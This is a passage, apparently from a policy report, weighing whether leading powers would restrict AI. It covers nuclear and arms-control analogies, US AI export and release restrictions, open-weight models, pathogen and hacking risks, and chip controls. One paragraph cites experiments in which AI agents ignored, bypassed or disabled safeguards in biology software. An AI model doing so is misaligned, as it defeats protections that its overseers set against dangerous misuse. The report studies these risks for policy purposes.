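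Gheorghe counts seven countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and only North Korea after that. The comparison somewhat overstates the cartel's effect, because the first seven include the United States and the Soviet Union, which had both tested bombs before the market took shape. The exceptions are better evidence for her theory, because North Korea and Iran got enrichment technology from Pakistan, which was outside the cartel.

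### When rivals stop sharing

Imagine that two superpowers can each offer to sell a country a nuclear reprocessing plant. The one that makes the sale gains 10, which includes the value of keeping its rival out. If both make offers, each has an even chance of making the sale, so each can expect to gain 5. Once either sells the plant, both face the danger that the buyer will make a bomb.

If each superpower loses 4 from that danger, both do better by competing, since each can expect to come out 1 ahead. If the loss is 8, competition leaves each 3 worse off on average, and both would prefer that nobody sold. But either could still gain 2 by selling while the other held back, so they need an agreement and a way to check compliance. If the loss is 12, neither wants to sell as long as the other refrains. Even then, a superpower that expects its rival to sell will make an offer too, because refusing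 would leave it facing the same danger with no chance of the sale.

Hostility between rivals makes selling the technology more valuable, since each side gains more by taking a customer from an enemy. Rivals tend to share until they fear the recipients more than they fear losing customers to each other. The superpowers took more than twenty years to get from Atoms for Peace to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and India got its plutonium in the meantime. Other sellers may never become frightened enough to stop. In the 1950s, the smaller suppliers assumed the superpowers would deal with proliferation, so they saw little reason to turn down business.

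### America's package deals

The current American AI export programme began with an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, a law firm's summary, gives the programme's aims as advancing American leadership in AI and making other countries less dependent on AI from foreign adversaries. Groups of companies put together a "full-stack" package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The rules exclude Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

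American officials have said openly why they want to export AI. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, said in March 2026 that America could not keep its lead in AI without selling the technology to its allies (International Trade Administration, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). In April he told the International Trade Administration that he wanted the next generation of AI infrastructure to use American "technology, standards, and values". By July the department had received 78 applications to its AI export programme, three times as many as it expected. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) quotes another Commerce official, David Fogel, calling the programme "a race America has to win".

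In November the department announced the first 33 groups it had chosen. It now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence", according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). American diplomats will offer foreign buyers a "menu" of packages. The chosen groups get faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. On 30 November the department opened a second route for companies that want help with a single deal and do not offer the full stack.

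Nobody yet knows whether the programme will win customers that American companies would not have won anyway. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) notes that selection brings government support but no export contract. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) urged the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft rather than just approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Such deals would give taxpayers little extra influence for their money.

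The government has also given foreign customers a reason to hesitate. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). A month later, PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reported that the restrictions were increasing businesses' interest in open alternatives. Being able to cut customers off gives a supplier influence, but doing so may lead them to look for another supplier.

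### Why developers publish their weights

The American government has encouraged open-weight models too. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that they had strategic value because they could become global standards. Official support has looked less certain in 2026. In early August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the government's voluntary reviews would exclude open models. Eight days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include them.

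The White House then left open-weight AI off a list of 15 critical technologies (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). By mid-October the administration still had not published its testing framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it unclear which models the framework covered. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

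Chinese developers have stronger reasons to publish their models. A foreign company can run an open model on its own machines, so it does not have to send its data to China or worry that Beijing will cut it off. Publishing also helps a developer that is short of chips, because users run the model on their own. Moonshot, for example, said in July that demand for its Kimi K3 model was pushing its chips to the limit, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

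A developer that trails the leaders also gives up less by publishing its models, since it could not have charged the leaders' prices anyway, and its free models make it harder for the leaders to keep charging them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, gave less commercial reasons in 2024, saying that publishing earned respect and helped attract talented people, and that secrecy would not hold competitors back for long.

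Some of these reasons would weaken if a Chinese company took the lead and could charge more for a closed model. Moonshot had not released the weights of its strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, when Artificial Analysis ranked it in October. A short delay would not prove that Moonshot's policy had changed, however.

The US government has considered procurement rules and cybersecurity warnings that would discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them outright. These measures could protect American AI companies' domestic sales, but they would have little effect on users in other countries and none on copies already downloaded.

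AI leaders could try a compromise like the one nuclear suppliers found between selling everything and selling nothing. A model on its developer's servers is a little like a reactor under inspection, because the supplier can monitor how customers use it and cut off supply. Publishing the weights is more like selling a reprocessing plant without inspections. The United States and China could agree to compete freely in selling access to hosted models, but restrict the release of weights for the most dangerous ones.

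The United States and China do not yet seem frightened enough of the recipients to restrict AI capabilities. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese experts on whether their countries could coordinate against misuse by non-state groups. But these experts meet unofficially, while the officials in charge of exports still talk about winning a race.

### Using the delay to prepare

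A leader's commercial gain from sharing AI does not make sharing safe, but Toner makes a separate safety argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that terrorists might use advanced AI to attack power grids or make biological weapons, but she objects to trying to keep such capabilities from them indefinitely. The cost of reproducing a given capability falls quickly, so governments would have to monitor more and more people, with less and less success.

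Toner would use the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". Governments could help power and water companies improve their security, get new defensive software into general use, and plan how to recover from a large cyberattack. They could also prepare for biological attacks by screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, watching for outbreaks and investing in vaccines that work against many strains. Toner is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples of the scale of work she has in mind.

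None of this requires developers to publish their strongest models immediately. Toner welcomes the existing delay before open models catch up, and would support limited restrictions to lengthen it. She disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues mainly about whether restriction should be the permanent defence against misuse or a way to gain time for other defences. She also limits her argument to misuse, and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

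The delay may be too short for some of this work, because water companies can take years to fix software flaws and open models are only about half a year behind closed ones at hacking. Governments can start earlier if they can see a capability coming. Toner thought in 2025 that governments already had enough warning about AI that could help novices make known pathogens, so by December 2026 they had had more than a year and a half to prepare.

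Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a model often cannot detect misuse. A request for a persuasive email may look the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster. An email provider has a better chance of stopping the fraud because it can see where the message came from and how many people received it. They also worry that confining AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because a flaw in one model could then affect many people at once.

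Restriction also has drawbacks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even so, it was only somewhat enforceable, and it was enforceable at all because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

### Attacks that outrun defence

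Resilience works best when society can survive the first few attacks and learn from them. Email providers, for example, can improve their filters after each new kind of fraud. But a contagious pathogen might kill millions of people before anyone could learn from it. Scientists at Moderna designed a covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, when the pandemic had already killed more than a million and a half people. Someone who designed a virus could also try to make existing vaccines useless against it.

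Supporters of resilience can reply that making a virus still takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill. DNA suppliers can refuse a suspicious order whether the customer used an open model, a closed one or a textbook. Masks and clean air also work against viruses nobody has seen before. These are good reasons to pay for such defences now, but the defences may not be ready, and a terrorist needs only one supplier that does not check its orders.

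Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer that is unsure whether its model could help someone make a pathogen has a reason to wait before publishing. Suppose a six-month delay deprives users of 5 units of benefit, and there is a one in ten chance that tests during that time will reveal a danger that would have caused 100 units of harm. The delay then prevents 10 units of harm on average, twice the benefit that users lose.

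This calculation assumes that nobody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. If a competitor publishes one after a month, the remaining five months of waiting protect very few people. The value of an American developer's caution therefore depends partly on what Chinese developers do. Similarly, the US refusal to sell South Korea a reprocessing plant would have achieved little if France had gone ahead with its own sale.

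## Would AI leaders be giving up anything they need?

How far a leading power will restrict a technology depends partly on what it would have to give up. Nixon renounced biological weapons that most of his armed services did not want to buy. If dangerous AI is like those weapons, a leading power would lose very little by giving it up. But if AI is more like steel or electricity, which a great power needs for almost everything it does, a leading power might agree that AI is dangerous and still refuse to give it up.

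### What earlier bans cost

Other countries have tried to ban weapons they disliked. We can compare the results by asking what each ban made its sponsor give up and what it made everyone else give up.

| Ban | Sponsor | Cost to the sponsor | Cost to others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privateering, 1856 | Britain, with France | Small, because Britain had the largest navy | Large for countries with small navies | Most maritime states joined; the United States refused |
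| Submarines, 1921–22 | Britain | A big submarine fleet, though Britain relied more on battleships | The cheapest defence available to weaker navies | No other major naval power agreed |
| Landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) | Canada, Norway and other middle-sized states | Small for most sponsors | Larger for states with big armies or hostile neighbours | More than 100 countries joined each treaty; the United States, Russia and China stayed out |
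| Destructive anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | United States | Small, because it kept its missiles and had already shown they worked | Larger for states that still wanted to test | More than 30 countries made the same pledge; Russia and China did not |

Privateers were privately owned ships that a government licensed to capture an enemy's merchant vessels. Britain had little need for them because it had the world's largest navy, and its merchant fleet, also the world's largest, was vulnerable to them. In 1856, after the Crimean War, it joined France and five other states in a declaration abolishing privateering. Britain did give something up, because the declaration also protected most enemy goods on neutral ships, and British warships had traditionally seized such goods.

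William Marcy, the American secretary of state, replied that a country with a small navy needed privateers to fight a country with a large one. He offered to join if the signatories would also stop their warships from seizing private property at sea. That would have deprived the British navy of one of its main uses, and Britain did not agree. Five years later, the Confederacy began licensing privateers against Union shipping, and Abraham Lincoln's government tried to join the declaration after all. The Union now had the stronger navy and the merchant ships at risk, much as Britain had in 1856.

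German submarines threatened to cut off Britain's food in 1917. At the Washington naval conference of 1921 and 1922, Britain proposed abolishing submarines and offered to scrap its own, but France, Italy, Japan and the United States refused. The French saw the submarine as a weapon for countries that could not afford a great fleet of battleships. Britain, like Meselson in his later argument about anthrax, wanted to keep weaker countries from having a weapon that could help them match stronger ones. The French understood this, and it gave them a reason to refuse.

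In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The following April, the United States promised not to carry out such tests. It had more satellites to lose than any other country, and it had already shot one down in 2008, so it gave up little more than the chance to practise. That December, the United Nations General Assembly backed the idea by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China voting against.

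The United States wanted the landmine treaty to make an exception for Korea, and stayed out when it did not get one. Some countries joined but later decided they had given up more than they had thought. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states all chose to leave after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

These few hand-picked cases don't prove a general rule, and there are counterexamples. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including some that both had recently spent heavily to deploy. Each gave up something it valued because the other did too. It is also hard to judge afterwards how much a country gave up, since a government that has signed a ban has good reason to describe the weapon as useless. At most, the table suggests that self-interest better explains why a country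 proposes a ban than whether others will accept it.

### What makes arms control work

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) look at past attempts at arms control and argue that success depends on desirability and feasibility. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against how horrible people think it is. Feasibility covers the social and political conditions that help or hinder a ban.

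Biological weapons were good candidates for a ban because they horrified people and militaries could do without them. Submarines had also horrified people by sinking passenger ships, but navies found them too useful to give up. A weapon's military value differs from country to country, which is why Canada and the United States could agree that landmines maim children and still disagree about banning them.

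A treaty restricting AI would be difficult to make work because nobody can force a powerful state to keep its word. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that states usually have to rely on reciprocity, with each complying as long as the others do. Reciprocity is harder to maintain when many actors can obtain the technology, or when one country's cheating gives the rest a reason to cheat too. A treaty is more likely to succeed if it clearly separates what it allows from what it forbids.

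Scharre and Lamberth think AI differs from landmines and missiles because it has many uses outside the armed forces. They conclude that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible. A landmine ban doesn't affect an army's payroll software, but a ban on military AI might cover that software as well as weapons unless it were worded very carefully.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

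Much of the writing on AI policy borrows from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do this and collects the main objections to the comparison. Governments built the first nuclear weapons, while private companies lead the development of AI. AI is software, which changes quickly and is hard for inspectors to monitor. After Hiroshima, governments had a common idea of what an atomic bomb could do, but they still disagree about the risks of AI.

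For a leader deciding whether to accept a ban, the most important difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI is a general-purpose technology. A country can renounce nuclear weapons and keep nuclear power. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5% or less, while a bomb typically needs about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. They have no similar measurement for telling an AI model that helps chemists from one that helps someone poison people.

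The 1987 missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Researchers are trying to work out what goes on inside AI models, but their methods cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

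Several works in Hatz's review share Hendrycks and colleagues' idea of controlling chips like uranium, but chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Trained models pose another problem that had no close equivalent in nuclear controls. Anyone who downloads one has the finished product, whereas a country that has enriched uranium still has to build a bomb.

Hatz also discusses the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international organisation should control all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, appeared to be offering to give up something it badly wanted, but it would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. An AI leader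 that offers to give up its best models only after everyone else has accepted inspections can probably expect a similar rejection.

Hatz thinks the comparison is still worth making, since learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful. This is a good reason to study the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it gives little support for copying it. The superpowers could promise other countries reactors in exchange for giving up bombs. It is less clear what an AI leader could offer a country that gave up advanced AI, since the civilian benefits and many of the dangers come from the same models.

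### The price of giving up a general model

A leading model can now do many kinds of work. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists results for its newest models in coding, office work, scientific research, protein design, hacking and robotics. A company that gave up such a model to prevent one kind of misuse would lose the income from its other uses. A government would lose economic growth as well as the military uses.

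AI leaders could give up a lot even by staying at their current capabilities. Anthropic's test results give a rough idea of what the company would have missed if it had stopped at its previous model, Fable 5.1. On a simulated robotics test, Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 64.9%. On a test of automating business tasks, the score rose from 31.4% to 51.4%. Companies tend to choose tests that make their new products look good, and a higher score does not always mean more useful work. But a leader considering a pause would have to expect that a rival might make similar gains in the meantime.

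Donald Trump has made it plain that he would not willingly give up the US lead in AI. On 21 May 2026 he called off signing an AI executive order because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). He signed a revised order 12 days later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

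### Giving up help with pathogens

Help with making pathogens is closer to the 1969 case. The United States has already renounced biological weapons, so its armed forces have no lawful use for an AI system that designs them. An AI company would gain very little from customers who wanted such a system. The country and the company would both lose a great deal if a terrorist used AI to start an epidemic.

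The difficulty is that general models come with this ability. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They found that all three gave accurate guidance, though none was a specialised biology model. They argue that safety assessments have relied too much on tacit knowledge, the practical skill supposedly learned only in a laboratory. Accurate instructions do not guarantee that a beginner would succeed, but they show that a developer can build a dangerous biology tool without intending to.

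How much a developer gives up therefore depends on how precisely it can remove a dangerous capability without damaging useful ones. Suppose a model is worth 100 to its developer, and help with dangerous biology accounts for 1 of that. If the developer could remove only that help, it would lose 1. If removing it also ruined the model's work on vaccines and other medicine, worth 8, the developer would lose 9. If it could not remove the help at all, it would have to accept the danger or give up the whole 100.

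### Can a developer remove only the dangerous part?

Anthropic sells its newest model in two versions, and comparing them helps estimate part of what AI leaders would give up by restricting capabilities. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to the public, and Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the safeguards lowered the score by less than one percentage point. Anthropic lists no separate Mythos scores for coding, office work or robotics, which suggests that the safeguards seldom interfere there.

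The safeguards probably sacrifice more useful capability in the fields they are meant to cover. For two hacking tests and one test of protein design, Anthropic lists only the score for Mythos, so outsiders cannot tell how much worse Fable does. Protein design is useful for making new medicines, and Fable may refuse to help even a biologist who plans no harm. Anthropic lets life scientists apply for fuller access, which recovers some of the lost value but requires them to prove who they are.

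But Fable's safeguards leave the dangerous capability in the model and stop the public from using it. Anthropic still has the unrestricted version, and anyone who stole the weights would have it too. In this report's terms, this is denial. It may be a sensible way to sell a powerful model, but at Pine Bluff Arsenal the Army destroyed the weapons themselves.

A developer could try to go further by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The main doubt is whether this gap in the model's knowledge would last. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body for leading developers, warns that people may be able to recover some of the missing knowledge by training the model further or connecting it to other tools. An AI agent might also use published papers and free software to imitate a specialised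 biology program whose makers had restricted access to it.

The brief raises a related problem with specialised programs. Many are hard to use without training in both biology and computing, which has kept some people from misusing them. But general AI agents can increasingly choose such a program, prepare its inputs and interpret its results for a beginner. The Frontier Model Forum cites experiments in which agents ignored, bypassed or disabled safeguards built into the programs. Combining a general model with a narrow program can therefore create a dangerous capability, even if each seemed acceptable when its developer tested it alone.

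Leaders have almost no reason to want dangerous biological capabilities, but they do want the knowledge of biology that surrounds them. This makes their position less like Nixon's in 1969 than it first appears, though even he kept defensive research when he renounced biological weapons. The evidence from Fable suggests that a developer can block public access to dangerous capabilities without making the model much less useful for other things. There is much less evidence that developers can permanently remove such a capability without making the model worse in other ways.

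### Hacking and Claude Mythos Preview

Leaders would find hacking harder to give up, because they want to use it themselves. Companies have to find the flaws in their software to repair them, and attackers look for the same flaws. Intelligence agencies also routinely break into foreign networks. A model that is good at programming is likely to be good at finding programming mistakes, so this ability may be even harder to separate from the rest of the model than knowledge of pathogens.

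In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities. Instead, it gave the model to a consortium of technology companies through Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). The project aimed to help defenders repair their software first. This fits Toner's idea of using the time before a capability spreads to prepare for it.

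About 40 organisations had access to Mythos at first, and Anthropic named only 12. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the unnamed ones included the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and is part of the Defense Department. The department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and was arguing in court that using its products threatened national security. Most organisations with access were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems, but Axios could not establish how the NSA was using it.

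The Financial Times later reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model. TechSpot adds that the NSA would neither confirm nor deny this, and that it was unclear whether anyone had used Mythos in a live operation. One person close to the arrangement thought the model would be useful for breaking into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The reasoning was that America's adversaries probably had similar systems.

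If these reports are right, the situation in 2026 was very different from that in 1969. Part of the Defense Department wanted Mythos so much that it used the model while the department was trying to cut off Anthropic, the company that made it. The two were in dispute because Anthropic wanted to restrict the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous drones, and the government refused to accept those limits.

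Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview, but it soon found a way to recover many of them. It extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and in June it released Fable 5, which it had pitched as a safer version of Mythos, to the public. Anthropic kept using its strongest model and selling it to chosen customers. Everyone else went without it, including criminals but also many companies and governments that would have liked to check their own software.

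### The White House chooses who gets new models

The American government then took a role in choosing who gets early access to the most capable models. Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary scheme for these models. The director of the NSA would decide which models it covered, based on secret tests of their hacking ability. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before any other partners, and officials would help select those partners.

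The order has a defensive purpose. It tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including advanced models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes. But it does not require the government to give up any capability. It aims to strengthen America's "global AI dominance", and it states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

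Ten days later, Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone because of the Commerce Department's order about foreign users. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 Sol model at the government's request. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that about 20 customers had approval to use the model. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default".

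It is still unclear how much control the government has. In July, CNBC cited two unnamed people who said that officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the White House approved releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the administration continued to call participation voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of Trump, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that participation was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's own announcement supports part of this account. The company said that it had planned a wider launch and was limiting the release at the government's request.

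The administration completed its unpublished testing framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner found it unclear even whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer would help in judging the policy's purpose, because a rule that kept models from allies would do more to protect an American advantage than one that kept them from criminals.

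These measures restricted other people's access but not the government's own, so the state was not restraining itself, even though its order restricted the leading country's own companies. If anything, the government's position improved, because it could examine new models before most companies could use them. American developers bore most of the burden through lost sales and delays, and customers had to wait.

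The government was also reluctant to let the restrictions last. On 8 July, 12 days after the limited release of GPT-5.6 began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared it for a broad launch. That was well short of the 30 days in Trump's order. Officials may have finished their checks quickly, or they may have worried about harming American companies. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), published while the limits were still in force, had warned that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers win customers abroad.

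Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, made a stronger objection to the action against Fable. O'Brien reports that Stamos reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on the model and found no risks beyond those already posed by other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. He called the government's action "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" if it wanted to beat China. Stamos works for an AI security company and was discussing one model, so his view does not settle whether other restrictions were worthwhile. But if he was right about Fable, the government made an American company withdraw a valuable product while attackers could get much the same help elsewhere.

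## Can restrictions last as AI gets cheaper?

Stamos's objection to the action against Fable will eventually apply to almost any AI restriction, because developers keep finding cheaper ways to build the same capability. A restriction that fails within weeks provides neither safety nor a lasting advantage, so much of a restriction's value depends on how long it lasts.

American control of cryptography failed as computers got cheaper. In 1943 the US Navy paid about $50,000 for each machine it used to break German codes, and for decades few organisations outside government could afford that kind of work. In 1977 academic researchers published a strong method of encryption. By the early 1990s home computers were fast enough to run it, and in 2000 the government dropped most of its limits on exporting encryption. Losing control of encryption probably did more good than harm because it mainly protects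 people, but cheap AI that helps people make pathogens would be much worse.

### How much time a restriction buys

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $17 million in a year and $1 million in about 2.6 years. A rich cult like Aum Shinrikyo could have afforded $1 million.

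The same arithmetic applies to a rival that has lost access to chips. If a leader cuts the rival's compute to a tenth, better methods take about 1.3 years to make up the difference. The delay is the logarithm of the cut divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain from better methods, so a hundredfold cut delays the rival only twice as long as a tenfold one.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues combined results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Meta had used the same methods to train models of several sizes in each generation, so the differences showed how much capability extra compute adds. Ho and colleagues attributed the industry progress that extra compute didn't explain to better algorithms, in which they included better training data. They estimated a fourfold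 gain each year from one generation and a twentyfold gain from another, and the full range ran from no gain to fiftyfold.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time for the cost to fall from $100 million to $1 million | Delay from a tenfold cut in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 4-fold | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 20-fold | 1.5 years | 9 months |
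| 50-fold | 1.2 years | 7 months |

These delays apply if the rival's compute stays flat after the cut. If it instead grows as fast as the leader's but remains a tenth as large, the rival will trail by less. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, having a tenth of the compute lowers a model's capability by about 0.39 points, and the best models were improving by about 0.55 points a year. The rival would therefore stay about eight months behind for as long as the shortage lasted.

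The calculation also assumes that the rival benefits from new methods as much as the leader does, which may overstate the rival's gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a new model design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large run 4 times as efficient. A developer short of chips would get less from such a discovery even if it learned every detail.

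Some of the gains also come from data that a company can keep private. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold, or slightly less than doubling each year. That is far slower than sixfold a year, perhaps because the experiments were small and covered only the first stage of training. But it may also mean that a rival relying on public knowledge would wait longer than 1.3 years.

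Algorithms have become more important since Ho and colleagues made their estimate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Chip controls may therefore slow a rival's discovery of better methods as well as its training runs.

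Finally, the rate might change. Ho and colleagues found that around April 2024 the best models began to improve almost twice as fast. If AI systems take over more of the research, better methods may arrive faster still, which would shorten every delay in the table.

### How the chip controls work

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security to ship chips above a set level of performance, and the rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' offices abroad. The bureau reminded companies of this requirement in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

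The US has both tightened and loosened its controls. In January 2025 Joe Biden's administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme that also covered some model weights, but four months later Donald Trump's administration announced that it would not enforce it. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell China the Nvidia H200, a powerful chip though no longer Nvidia's best. Officials used to refuse such sales by default, and now they review them case by case.

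A Chinese developer could also rent chips abroad instead of importing them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report that one company ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia. The licensing rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Without a licence, a data centre can supply Chinese companies with at most the equivalent of roughly 750 Nvidia H100s, which went on sale in 2022.

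According to Morrison Foerster, the rule closes some obvious loopholes. An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked data centres, and it needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already supply more than the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on to China. American companies operating in those countries are mostly exempt.

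Nobody outside the trade knows how many chips reach China illegally. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* includes the headline of another of its investigations, into more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China, but those sales were not necessarily illegal. Smuggling matters because it gives a rival more compute, which shortens the delay. If restrictions meant to cut compute tenfold only cut it threefold, a rival with flat compute loses about seven months instead of 1.3 years.

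The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. China's government set up a third state fund for the chip industry in 2024, with about $47 billion, roughly as much as the first two combined. In 2023, Huawei had released a phone with the kind of advanced Chinese-made processor that American officials had hoped to prevent. The effort predates the controls, since the first fund was set up in 2014. But Chinese developers had generally preferred Nvidia's chips, and companies that cannot buy them have to help make the domestic ones work.

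This has not yet replaced what China lost. Ahmed counts China's still-maturing chips and software among the reasons its models may fall behind. If those chips and software mature, the United States will have given up sales, created a competitor, and lost the ability to cut off China's supply. That is one argument for selling China chips like the H200. Such sales may keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia, but they also shorten the delay that restrictions cause.

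A leader may also trade its restrictions away when each side controls something the other needs. In November 2025, the United States suspended a rule for one year that had extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. In return, China suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

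### How far behind are Chinese and open models?

Before the November rule, the best Chinese models seemed to be catching up. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) quotes Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the performance gap fell to 6% in June, from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla put the lag of Chinese open models at four months, matching Epoch AI's average.

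Hacking is the main exception. Barry puts the lag there at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Four to seven months is probably the best current estimate of how far open models lag, but the real gap may be longer if developers have tuned these models to public tests.

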